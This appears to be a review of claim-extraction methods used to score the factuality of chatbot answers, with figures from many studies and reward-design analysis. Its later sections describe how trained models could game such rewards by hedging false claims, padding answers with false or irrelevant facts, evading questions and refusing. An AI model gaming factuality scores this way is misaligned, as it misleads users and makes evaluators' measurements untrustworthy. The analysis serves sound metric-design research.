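Splitting a sentence can remove the connection that made it informative. One answer said that music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals such as dopamine. The extracted claims included "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" and "Dopamine is a brain chemical", but none of them linked music to dopamine. If that link were false, every claim could still pass. GPT-4o, used as a grader, counted the missing link as covered. In another example, six short claims about gene therapy mentioned genetic diseases, corrected genes and affected cells, but no single claim explained how the treatment works.

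Claimify also loses facts by discarding some sentences as ambiguous. One such sentence mentioned recyclable plastic bags tested by Adidas, Kering and PVH. A search could have confirmed the tests whichever reading of the sentence was right.

Song and colleagues compared their trained Mistral-7B extractor with GPT-4, a larger model, on 300 sentences. The outputs were identical for 44% of them. On the rest, the two usually did about equally well, but Mistral sometimes left out small words that made a claim specific. It also sometimes extracted claims from text after the sentence marked for extraction, which could make a fact count twice.

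An extractor can misclassify list items when its context window leaves out the line that shows whether they are advice or reports. It may then treat a recommendation as something that happened, or skip a real event. If each item is one sentence long, Claimify's window excludes that line from the sixth item onward and VeriScore's from the fourth, although both also receive the user's question. A larger window would help, as would passing the heading along with each item, which Claimify's design allows.

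A list's introduction can turn an item that reads like advice into a checkable claim. One answer began a list with "Some of the ways to improve public health literacy and promote health education are:" and included an item about providing information that people can understand. With the introduction, the item asserts that such information improves health literacy, which researchers could test. GPT-4o missed this connection when it listed the sentence's elements, and Metropolitansky and Larson counted the result as an error.

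The benchmark gives little idea of how often such mistakes occur, because Metropolitansky and Larson removed incomplete statements before scoring, such as "Monitoring the conservation status of species that are at risk of extinction". Many list items have this form, and chatbots write many lists, so error rates on unfiltered answers could be noticeably higher.

### Evidence from newer models

VeriScore's extraction method is still in use. *Beyond Precision* (2026) adopts it directly, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses VeriScore to compare ways of training models to be accurate. A newer model might follow the same prompt with fewer omissions, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a rerun of the coverage benchmark to test this.

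Magomere and colleagues ran VeriScore's prompt on the Bing answers in 2026, though with Llama-3.1-8B, an older and smaller model. The prompt produced 28 claims per answer, compared with 73 from FActScore's. They also tested whether the resulting verdicts matched human verdicts on whole answers. Averaged over accurate and inaccurate answers, agreement was 52% for VeriScore and 50% for FActScore, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison confirms that VeriScore extracts far fewer claims, but the verdicts are too inaccurate to show which set of claims is better.

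*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) provides the closest evidence on omissions. The study used Grok 4.1 Fast to extract claims from the summaries that Google places above its search results, and two annotators checked the model's work on 100 summaries. Only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, a precision of 98.3%, but the model missed 273 facts, for a recall of 83.2%. It missed at least one fact in 62 of the 100 summaries. The annotators' rules covered faithfulness, splitting, clarity and comments about the source itself, but had no separate rule for opinions, so the study does not test how well the model separates opinion from fact.

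Peer reviews are a harder test because they mix observations about a paper with judgements of its worth. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared extractors on reviews from two machine learning conferences. The small model Qwen3-4B had an F1 score of 0.707, and GPT-5-mini reached 0.915, mainly because it missed fewer claims. To limit costs, the team built its benchmark with the small model, then filtered out rhetorical questions, speculation and uncheckable comments. Another model still labelled 356 of the remaining 800 claims subjective, perhaps because the filter did not specifically target judgements of quality or novelty. Uncheckable claims can remain even when the extractor is told to check for them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), 9.1% of claims were impossible to evaluate although the extraction prompt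 included a verifiability step.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used expert-annotated research reports to test separately how well models find claims and how well they sort them into verifiable and non-verifiable. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini found between 91% and 96% of the claims the experts had marked. Their F1 scores for sorting were only 79 to 81, with GPT-5.2 barely better than GPT-5-mini.

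However, "verifiable" has a narrower meaning in that test. A claim counts only if the report cites a source for it, either beside the claim or earlier in the text. For example, the test classes as non-verifiable a claim that new solar panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. VeriScore or Claimify could reasonably extract that claim, because an engineering test could settle it. The F1 scores therefore show that newer models still struggle to apply this citation rule. The models may do better or worse with a rule based on whether evidence could exist.

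## How much of an answer goes unscored

Researchers have measured unscored text in several ways, so their figures are not interchangeable. Some count claims per sentence, some count sentences that yield no claim, and others count extracted claims that cannot be checked. None of these measures gives the share of an answer's words that goes unscored.

### Claims per sentence

Song and colleagues ran VeriScore's extractor on GPT-4's answers to 200 prompts in each of eight domains. For each answer, they divided the number of claims by the number of sentences, then averaged the results.

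| Type of text | Claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.03 |
| Shared ChatGPT conversations | 0.92 |
| Factual questions with short answers | 1.00 |
| Lay questions from Reddit | 1.71 |
| History questions from Reddit | 1.90 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Questions about specific objects and concepts | 2.24 |
| Continuations of non-fiction books | 2.31 |

Biographies, the genre FActScore was designed for, contain more than twice as many claims per sentence as the conversations that ChatGPT users shared. The stories averaged 34 sentences, and a typical story yielded about one claim.

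One sentence can yield several claims, so a ratio of 0.92 claims per sentence does not mean that 92% of the sentences contained a claim. When Metropolitansky and Larson ran VeriScore's prompt on Bing Chat's answers, it produced 7,475 claims from 6,490 sentences, or 1.15 per sentence. But 60% of the sentences yielded no claims, and the rest averaged 2.85 each. If claims clustered in the same way in the shared ChatGPT conversations, a ratio of 0.92 would mean that about two-thirds of the sentences went unscored. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different texts and models.

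### Sentences that yield no claim

The share of sentences without a claim is easier to interpret, but it varies widely between methods. The table covers all 396 Bing Chat answers. Factcheck-GPT and AFaCTA have no figure in the last column because they only classified sentences here.

| Method | Sentences with no claim | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 1.3% | 61 |
| DnD | 3.5% | 73 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 28.5% | – |
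| AFaCTA | 29.1% | – |
| Claimify | 41.7% | 32 |
| VeriScore | 59.6% | 19 |

Every row used the same answers and the same underlying model, so the differences come from the methods. An evaluator who switched from SAFE to VeriScore would score two in five sentences instead of nearly all of them.

Human annotators found no factual claim in 37% of the sentences in Metropolitansky and Larson's evaluation sample. That percentage is of 5,900 sentences and excludes about 590 that the researchers had already removed because they were fragments, questions, list introductions, references or too ambiguous for Claimify to interpret. Including the removed sentences would put the share for the complete answers between 34%, if all of them contained a claim, and 43%, if none did. The true figure is probably nearer 43%, because references and introductions rarely count as claims.

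VeriScore skips far more sentences than people would. In the evaluation sample, 36% of the sentences it skipped contained a factual claim, compared with 10.5% of those Claimify skipped.

### What people ask chatbots for

Bing Chat wrote its answers from search results, often in response to questions about history, science or current events. Everyday requests probably produce more text that a scorer would exclude than these do. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that practical guidance made up about 29% of ChatGPT use, and that guidance, writing help and requests for information together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Their data end in July 2025, so the mix may have changed since.

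These figures describe what people asked for, so they can't be converted into a share of sentences. "Practical guidance" includes tutoring, and a lesson on photosynthesis may consist almost entirely of checkable facts. The answer to a factual question can also include advice, as when someone asks what a drug does and the chatbot adds that they should see a doctor. Writing help is even harder to score for factuality, because a draft such as an email to a landlord about a broken boiler may be full of specific statements that the user supplied and no search could confirm.

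Even so, the figures suggest that tests on biographies and encyclopedic questions cover an unusually checkable part of what chatbots write. The shared ChatGPT conversations in VeriScore's data are closer to ordinary use, and they had a lower density of claims than any other category except fiction. But they are not a random sample, because users chose which conversations to share.

### Uncheckable claims that pass the filter

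An extractor's filter can also let uncheckable content through. The best count comes from JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark from October 2026. Niwa and colleagues took 85 questions based on misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. They collected two answers to each question from a pool of eleven language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

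Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, then extracted the claims. Its prompt ended with an instruction to check that each claim was concrete and objectively verifiable, and to revise it if necessary. Three professional annotators labelled every extracted claim, using up to ten web pages per claim from a preselected list of sites. They also recorded whether the claim directly answered the question, gave supplementary information or was irrelevant.

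| Label | Direct answer | Supplementary | Irrelevant | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 250 | 625 | 54 | 929 |
| Refuted | 70 | 172 | 8 | 250 |
| Not enough information | 140 | 345 | 74 | 559 |
| Unevaluable | 23 | 108 | 44 | 175 |
| Total | 483 | 1,250 | 180 | 1,913 |

A claim is "unevaluable" if no evidence could settle it, even in principle. Of all the claims, 175 (9.1%) were unevaluable. The share was highest among irrelevant claims (24%) and lowest among claims that directly answered a question (5%, or 23 claims).

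The annotators' guidelines divide unevaluable claims into four subtypes:

- **Relative evaluation.** The claim uses a word such as "large" or "sufficient" without a standard of comparison. One example states that the Japanese government allocates a large budget to scholarships for international students.
- **Hypothetical conditional.** The claim describes what would follow from an event without asserting that the event took place. The example is that the truth will come to light if a certain incident really did occur.
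- **Statement about the speaker.** The chatbot describes its own position or limits, as in "I cannot provide detailed information about specific incidents or individuals."
- **Value or normative statement.** The claim asserts what is good or what someone should do, as in "The government should be more transparent."

Niwa and colleagues do not report how many claims fell into each subtype, although the subtypes raise different concerns. A chatbot's statement about its own limits contains no hidden factual error about the world, but the claim about scholarships might, because readers could badly misjudge the sum. Under the guidelines, that claim would be checkable if the answer gave the figure of 22.2 billion yen, but an extractor can't add a figure missing from the answer.

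Some of the 23 unevaluable direct answers may also be refusals. The guidelines count "I do not know" as a direct answer because it responds to the question, even though it gives no information. If most of the 23 were refusals, few answers depended on a value judgement or a vague comparison.

None of the subtypes covers an unconditional forecast. "Heat pump prices will fall by 2035" is not a hypothetical, a value judgement or a statement about the speaker. An annotator following these guidelines would probably have to mark it "not enough information", the same label as a claim about the past for which the pages had no evidence.

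The 9.1% figure is conservative because a claim counted as unevaluable only if all three annotators gave it that label. If two called a claim unevaluable and the third marked it "not enough information", the third annotator's label stood. A current extractor, however, might let fewer unevaluable claims through than Llama-3-8B did.

The 9.1% is also a share of only the claims left after extraction, so it measures how much the filter missed, not how much of the original answers Llama dropped or reworded to make verifiable. It therefore can't be compared with or added to the 37% of Bing Chat sentences that contained no factual claim.

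Niwa and colleagues left out the 175 claims when they tested six models as verifiers, because none of the remaining labels fitted them. A working pipeline has no annotators to remove these claims, so its verifier has to give a verdict on everything the extractor passes on, including the claim that the government should be more transparent.

### Checkable claims that the evidence does not settle

Far more claims in JSFactCheckBench, 559 (29%), were checkable but unresolved, and the annotators marked them "not enough information". The guidelines illustrate this label with the claim that Ohtani was born at 21:03 on July 5, 1994. The claim is either true or false, and somebody may have recorded the exact minute, but an annotator who finds no page that mentions it can't judge the claim.

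Empty searches were rarely the cause, as only two of the 1,913 claims had no page from an approved site, and the average was 9.4 pages per claim. However, the search left out PDF files, which many governments use for official reports, and annotators could not use pages behind a login or paywall. A more thorough search would probably have settled some of the 559 claims.

Together, the unevaluable and unresolved claims made up 38% of the total and 34% of the claims that directly answered the question, which were the most important ones. The extractor had kept all of these unevaluable and unresolved claims, but none received a verdict of true or false.

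This count also depends on the annotators' labelling conventions. If an answer said that the Japan Meteorological Agency had *not* announced something, and none of the pages mentioned such an announcement, the annotators marked the claim as supported. That is a sensible way to treat a denial of a rumour, but it counts missing evidence as support. A stricter rule would have left such claims unresolved.

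The share of unresolved claims was higher in VeriScore's verification study, in which annotators judged 320 claims using only search results.

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive: no evidence on at least one part | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive: evidence conflicts | 7 | 2.2% |

All three annotators judged 50 of these claims, and a single annotator judged each of the others. These annotators saw titles, links and short snippets, while those in the Japanese study could read whole pages. This difference may explain part of the gap between 42% and 29%. The claims in the two studies also came from different kinds of text.

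Of the 144 claims that Song and colleagues merged into the "unsupported" group, only nine, or 6%, conflicted with the evidence.

Some of the inconclusive claims were too general to check. Others combined several facts, and at least one of the facts, or the connection between them, was missing from the search results. Longer claims are more likely to have this problem. Song and colleagues compared 200 claims from FActScore's biographies with 200 from GPT-4's answers to lay questions, and found an average length of 7 words in the biographies and 12 in the answers. They also examined 40 claims by GPT-4o that VeriScore's verifier had labelled unsupported, and found no direct evidence against any of them. One credited Marshall's leadership and "strategic acumen" with the flawless execution of a field manoeuvre in the Philippines. A historian might assess this after reading several accounts of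 the exercise, but ten snippets are very unlikely to be enough.

### Links between facts

Splitting a long claim makes it easier to verify but can leave a link unscored, as with music and dopamine. One sentence says that Chuck Norris's karate victory "solidified" his reputation. An extractor could split it into one claim about the victory and another about the reputation. A search could then support both, with the tournament result and a magazine profile that praises him, without checking whether the victory solidified his reputation.

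Neither claim covers whether the victory strengthened the reputation, which might rest on later fights and films. The answer then gets credit for two supported claims, even though nobody checked the sentence's main point.

Keeping the claim whole also has a drawback, because the verifier must find evidence for the victory, the reputation and the connection, and should label the whole claim unsupported if it finds only the first two. Song and colleagues found the same difficulty with a statement that the impeachment of Andrew Johnson set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. They argue that splitting the statement into smaller claims would lose critical context, because the facts about the impeachment matter only as support for the precedent.

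None of the counts above includes lost links. The sentence about Norris yielded two claims and both received a verdict, so it doesn't add to the count of sentences without claims or the count of unresolved claims. Explanations are full of words such as "because", "led to" and "therefore", so this gap could be large in answers to users who want to know why something happened.

### Analysis and forecasts in research reports

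AI research reports emphasize interpretation more than typical chatbot answers do. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) provide the largest relevant count in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*. They had four AI agents write 1,440 memos on 30 companies over 12 quarters, using only official documents such as financial filings and earnings releases. A program then extracted 77,272 claims, including analytical judgements, and checked them against the same documents.

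| Agent | Claims per memo | Not applicable | Unverified | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.2 | 19.1% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code | 49.8 | 8.4% | 10.6% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 9.7% | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 10.6% | 6.7% | 1.2% |

Luo and colleagues use "not applicable" for content that cannot be directly fact-checked and "unverified" for checkable claims that the documents neither confirm nor refute. Together, these make up about 20% of all claims. Luo and colleagues count neither as an error, but they keep both in the denominator, unlike a pipeline that excludes such content.

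Codex wrote about 12 "not applicable" claims per memo and Claude Code about four, although both followed the same instructions on length and structure. The amount of unscored content therefore depends partly on which model writes the report. Some of the difference could also come from sorting errors, since 9% of the 500 extracted claims checked by hand had been given the wrong type.

These memos probably contain less speculation than ordinary investment research. The prompt required a section on "Forward-Looking Signals" but prohibited ratings, price targets, and guidance or valuation assumptions that the documents did not support. The agents could, for example, report a company's own sales forecast, which the program could look up in the earnings release, but they were not supposed to add their own forecasts.

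Even under these restrictions, an investment practitioner who read individual memos closely found statements about events after the reporting period, some presented as established facts. The documents ended too early to contradict these statements, so they were likely to be labelled unverified rather than refuted. Luo and colleagues note that this could happen even when the memo's entire outlook depended on such a claim.

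Full equity reports contain what the memos left out. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-written reports with those of professional analysts. It assesses revenue and earnings forecasts, target share prices and buy or sell recommendations separately from its checks of individual claims. Even an accurate factuality score for such a report could therefore be of almost no use in deciding whether to buy the shares.

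The balance can shift over the course of one text, as it does in a report by Nomad, the system that explores document collections. The report, whose outline Jia and colleagues published, argues that hiring more health and care workers would offset job losses from automation. Apart from the summary and a chart that Nomad later did not draw because it lacked the data, the outline had five sections. Two set out the problem and the evidence. The other three dealt mainly with what might happen or what people should do: a scenario for 2030, recommendations to governments and employers, and a timeline of reforms.

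Jia and colleagues chose this single example to illustrate their system, so it can't be used to estimate an average. A factuality score also wouldn't skip those three sections completely, because Nomad's evaluation extracts specific facts such as quantities, dates and named entities, and a recommendation can contain all of these. But the extractor could take a budget figure from a recommendation without assessing whether the recommendation was good.

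Before Nomad wrote the report, its verifier gave the central argument 8 out of 10. It checked five supporting points, including a shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030 and an estimate that investment in care could create up to 299 million jobs. The claim that these jobs would cushion the fall in workers' share of national income remained an inference that, according to the verifier, needed dedicated economic modelling. Two of the five points were projections, and the verifier could confirm only that UN agencies had published them.

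## How exclusion changes scores and what models learn from it

Suppose the homeowner who asked about heating gets a ten-sentence answer, and an extractor that excludes nothing finds one claim in each sentence. Four claims are checkable. Evidence supports three, but the fourth, that heat pumps typically last 40 years, is false. The other six are opinions, advice and forecasts, and the search finds no support for them. The table shows the scores under different treatments, with K (the number of supported claims needed for full recall) set at 4.

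| Treatment | Claims (C) | Supported (S) | Precision | F1@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract everything | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Exclude the six uncheckable sentences | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Exclude them, and the answer hedges the false claim | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Exclude them, and the answer hedges a true claim | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Exclusion raises precision from 0.30 to 0.75 without any change to the answer. The F1@4 comparison is slightly artificial, because K would normally be higher for an extractor that extracts everything. With K at 10, the first row's F1 score would be 0.30.

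The last two rows assume that the extractor drops a sentence such as "A heat pump could last 40 years." An extractor that removes the hedge and keeps the claim, as ChatGPT did for Factcheck-GPT, leaves the score at 0.75, so hedging does not raise it. Whether a model is rewarded for hedging could therefore depend on the extractor.

The averaging method also affects scores. Amatya and colleagues tested a training method called FAITH, which produced a model that often replied with a single word. Its precision on a set of fact-seeking instructions was 0.101 when answers without claims scored zero and 0.781 when they were left out of the average, which implies that only about 13% of its answers contained a claim. Changing the pool of models that determines K moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

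### When stating a claim raises the score

The worked example leads to a general rule. While S is below K, F1@K equals 2S / (C + K). Call its current value F, and let p be the chance that the verifier will support one more claim. Adding the claim raises C by 1 and raises S by p on average, so the expected score becomes

2(S + p) / (C + K + 1)

This is higher than F when 2S + 2p is greater than F(C + K) + F. Because F(C + K) equals 2S, those terms cancel and leave

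p > F / 2

For precision alone, the same steps give p > S / C, where S / C is the current precision. In the second row of the table, the thresholds are 0.375 for F1@4 and 0.75 for precision, so adding a claim with a 50% chance of support would raise the expected F1@4 but lower the expected precision. Hedging a claim already in the answer raises the expected score if the claim's chance of support is below the threshold.

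The thresholds also imply that, in the example, an unsupported claim lowers F1@4 by 0.6 times as much as a supported claim raises it. For precision, the ratio is three.

Adding a claim raises the expected F1@K score if its chance of being supported exceeds a threshold. While the number of supported claims (S) is below K, this threshold never exceeds one half, and it is lowest for the worst answers. At an F1@K of 0.30, even a claim with a 20% chance of support raises the expected score. Once S reaches K, recall cannot rise any further, so the threshold jumps to slightly above the current precision. For an answer with 20 supported claims out of 25, adding a claim with a 50% chance of support raises the expected score if K is 26 but lowers it if K is 20, where the threshold is about 0.80.

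Rajendhran and colleagues present VeriFastScore as fast enough to use in training, but their recall formula, C / K, also counts unsupported claims. In the worked example, this removes any gain from hedging the false claim, since F1@4 is 0.86 either way. In a shorter answer with three supported claims and a K of 10, adding a false fourth claim raises the score from 0.46 to 0.52. A model trained on the published formula could therefore score higher by padding short answers with false claims.

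In all these formulas, p is the chance that the verifier supports a claim, which can differ a lot from the chance that the claim is true. Amatya and colleagues had two people check 300 claims that VeriScore had judged. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on such verdicts would learn to avoid some true claims, particularly obscure ones that ten search snippets rarely confirm.

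### Calibration and evasion

A hedge is useful when it reflects real doubt. If a model's training gives it little basis for the 40-year figure, "I'm not certain, but I have seen a figure of 40 years" lets the homeowner know to check it. Excluding the hedged sentence from scoring encourages this welcome caution.

The scorer would treat several other rewrites the same way. The answer could omit the lifespan, say "A heat pump could well last 40 years", or substitute "A heat pump is a wonderful long-term investment". Each version leaves three claims, all supported, and an F1@4 of 0.86. But only some of them help the reader, and the "could well" version may mislead almost as much as the original, because many readers would remember it as 40 years.

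If the extractor drops hedged sentences, an answer that hedges everything scores poorly under F1@K because it loses recall. But an answer needs only K supported facts for full recall, and it can hedge everything else without lowering its score. When K is 4, an answer with four plainly stated facts and ten hedged falsehoods scores a perfect 1. Under precision alone, one safe fact and any number of hedged falsehoods would be enough for a perfect score.

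Hedging is calibrated rather than evasive when a model hedges its false claims far more often than its true ones. Readers can then use the hedges to judge which sentences to doubt, which they can't do if the model hedges everything equally. The right threshold also depends on the reader, since someone choosing a drug dose needs far more certainty than someone settling an argument about trivia, but F/2 depends only on the answer's own score.

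Rewards for short questions usually include an explicit score for declining to answer. KnowRL, another method in the study by Amatya and colleagues, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for an error. Answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − (1 − p) > 1, which means the model's chance of being correct, p, must be more than two in three. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for an error, which lowers the threshold to one in ten. Either threshold can be criticised, but the designers chose it, whereas the threshold under exclusion is a by-product of the extractor, the value of K and the quality of the rest of the answer.

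### Errors in the content an extractor misses

The example so far assumes the extractor keeps every checkable claim the answer states plainly. Real extractors miss some, which biases the score if the missed claims are more or less accurate than the rest.

Here is a hypothetical case. An extractor keeps 56% of the checkable content, which is the recall that VeriScore achieved on Bing Chat's answers. Suppose that 10% of this content is wrong, as is 30% of the 44% that the extractor misses. The reported precision is 0.90, but the true precision is

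0.56 × 0.90 + 0.44 × 0.70 = 0.81

The gap equals the share missed multiplied by the difference in accuracy, 0.44 × 0.20, or about 0.09. This gap could reverse a ranking. A second model with a 12% error rate throughout would score 0.88 and rank below the first, although it is more accurate.

The direction of the bias is unknown, because the study that measured VeriScore's recall did not check whether the missed details were true. VeriScore's prompt favours names and numbers. If models get these wrong more often than general statements, the missed content is more accurate than the kept content and the score is too low. If models make most of their errors in explanations, the score is too high.

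Training against such an extractor could widen the gap between reported and true precision. If training halves the errors in the content the extractor keeps and doesn't change the errors in the rest, reported precision rises from 0.90 to 0.95, but true precision rises only from 0.81 to 0.84.

### Calibration-Aware Generation

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and mistakes in it can carry over into the answer. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to label the reliability of each reasoning step as they write it, then build the answer from the reliable steps. They call this method Calibration-Aware Generation.

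To make training examples, a model first reasons and answers as usual. VeriScore then splits each reasoning step into claims and checks them. A step is labelled reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, and unreliable if it doesn't. Sentences with no checkable content are labelled nonverifiable. GPT-5 then uses these labels to rewrite the original answer. It is instructed to state reliable content without hedging and to "downweight, soften, or omit" anything that depends on unreliable steps. It may use nonverifiable sentences for structure and flow, but not as a basis for factual claims. The model being trained learns from the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers to 5,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Smaller models also go through a second stage, in which a larger trained model guides them on their own outputs.

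The table shows VeriScore results before and after the first stage, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% → 70.8% | 79.4% → 73.1% | 65.6% → 69.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% → 72.5% | 79.9% → 78.8% | 67.5% → 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% → 70.4% | 67.7% → 79.0% | 61.5% → 71.8% |

Precision rose by 8 to 11 points in these three models. The method also shortened the Qwen models' answers by 56–63%, but their reasoning by only 3–13%. Recall fell much less than length, so most of the deleted text did not contribute to recall. That text may have consisted of unsupported claims, supported claims beyond K, or advice and opinion, which VeriScore never counts. Removing unsupported claims would be a clear improvement, but removing advice and opinion might be a loss to the user. Luo and colleagues do not separate these possibilities or report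 how often GPT-5 softened a doubtful claim instead of omitting it.

VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the main test, so it is hard to tell whether the trained models became more accurate or only better at avoiding unsupported claims. There is some independent evidence of improvement, because the models also did better on two question-answering benchmarks and in most comparisons of their answers to ordinary chatbot questions, judged for fluency, coherence and accuracy. None of these tests measures whether useful advice survived the rewriting.

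One experiment confirms that the labels control how long the model's answers are. Randomly switching unreliable labels to reliable made the answers longer, and the reverse switch made them shorter.

Luo and colleagues justify their threshold with a model in which a correct step gains u₁, an incorrect one loses u₂ and an omitted one scores nothing. A step is then worth stating if its chance of being correct is at least u₂ / (u₁ + u₂). In tests of thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6, values around 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. These are close to the 0.36 that the F/2 rule gives for an answer with an F1@K of 0.72, but the comparison is rough because their threshold applies to the share of supported claims in a whole reasoning step.

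The same study shows that F1@K does penalize outright refusal. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 61.5% to 24.2% when Luo and colleagues trained it to abstain when uncertain.

### What models learn from claim-based rewards

Reinforcement learning optimizes a score more directly. A model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If opinions and hedges can't lower the score, the model may learn to write more of them.

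No published study appears to have measured whether training shifts models' answers toward excluded content. That would require counting hedges, opinions and sentences without claims in answers from before and after training. Researchers have instead counted claims, but a lower count could come from shorter answers or from vaguer ones of the same length.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore as a reward to train Llama-3.1-8B. They first cut the time to check an answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. The reward had up to three parts: smoothed precision, S / (C + 1); detail, λ log(1 + S); and relevance, a bonus when a judge model preferred the answer to a reference answer. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original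 model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

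In the second row, the total number of claims fell by 12% while the number of supported claims rose. This does not match the warning in the paper's introduction that a reward for factuality alone produces much shorter and less detailed answers. Part of the reason may be the formula, since S / (C + 1) increases slightly with every extra claim at the same precision. Detail was lost at an earlier stage, when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten sampled answers. This raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

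Answers became less relevant under the precision reward. Adding the detail reward made this worse, because the model included more general statements that were true but beside the point. In an early run, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It identified him as an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer evaded the question, but its facts were checkable, so they still counted toward the score. The relevance bonus brought the win rate back above 50%, as long as the weight on detail stayed small.

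Later attempts to reproduce this result have been less encouraging. Amatya and colleagues ran a tenth of the published training steps with a less compute-intensive method of updating the model. Precision rose by one to three points, and supported claims fell by about a tenth. In a side-by-side test of five factuality-training methods, nearly all the apparent gains over the original model were not statistically significant. Luo and colleagues used a VeriScore reward as a baseline. For Llama-3.1-8B, it left precision almost unchanged at 63.0% but raised recall from 67.7% to 80.6%, so the model mainly learned to supply more claims.

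For every method that wrote long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained true but irrelevant claims. Removing them lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on general instructions. Those figures are upper limits, because in the human check, the model that judged relevance was right on only 55% of the claims it removed.

FLAME, one of the five methods, avoids part of the problem by sorting prompts. It ranks answers by factual precision only when the instruction calls for facts, and otherwise by how well they follow the instruction. Requests for poems or opinions therefore don't push the model to add or avoid claims. But the precision ranking also misses factual errors in replies to requests for advice, just as excluding sentences misses the errors in them.

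### Rewards that allow no errors

Some rewards require every claim in an answer to be correct. This strongly favors answers with fewer claims, because each added claim lowers the chance of reward unless it is certain to be supported. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of support, an answer with five claims earns the reward 77% of the time and one with ten claims earns it 60% of the time.

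Wang and colleagues (2025) combined a reward of this kind with explicit exclusion. A judge model labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or "no_rad", which covers sentences that need no factual support, such as opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers. An answer earns the main reward of 1 if every sentence is supported or "no_rad", so replacing a risky fact with an opinion or a disclaimer never lowers this part of the reward. A separate penalty for thin answers limits this strategy, but it subtracts at most 0.2.

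Accuracy rose and answers contained fewer claims. For Qwen3-4B, the share of correct claims on LongFact, a set of open factual questions, rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, while the average number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7. On questions about a supplied document, that average fell from 8.5 to 4.2. The share of FActScore biographies with no errors rose from 5% to 44%. Refusals could account for most of the 44%, because the study counts a refusal with no claims as correct and the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the FActScore questions.

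Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to make the answers fuller. The first gave a bonus when a judge rated the answer more informative than the original model's, but the number of claims hardly changed. They suspect the judge marked down the longer original answers for their errors. The second rewarded answers for their number of claims relative to the original model's answer. This increased the number of claims but gave the lowest accuracy on all three benchmarks.

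*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also uses an all-or-nothing reward, but with a different safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour, which is meant to preserve correct answers. It also accepts "I do not know" on short questions. According to Luo and colleagues, an answer passes if the verifier finds no contradiction with the retrieved documents. That rule does not penalise opinions, hedges or factual claims that the documents do not mention. The exempt part could be very large, since VeriScore's annotators found far more inconclusive claims than contradicted ones.

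### Paying for what an answer should contain

A reward can also specify the content that a good answer needs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, wrote a rubric for each training question, listing required and optional points. The coverage score gives up to 0.8 for the required points and adds credit for optional ones only when the required list is complete. Their best-balanced reward was

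0.5 × grounding + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × relevance

where grounding is 1 if no sentence is unsupported or contradicted and 0 otherwise. A single bad sentence loses half the reward, but the answer keeps its credit for coverage.

The table compares this mixture with simpler rewards. "Grounded" is the share of answers with no unsupported or contradicted sentences, and "claims" is the average number of factual sentences. The reward for grounding, detail and relevance follows Chen and colleagues' design but uses the all-or-nothing grounding term.

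| Reward | Qwen3-4B: grounded | Coverage | Claims | DeepSeek 8B: grounded | Coverage | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Grounding | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
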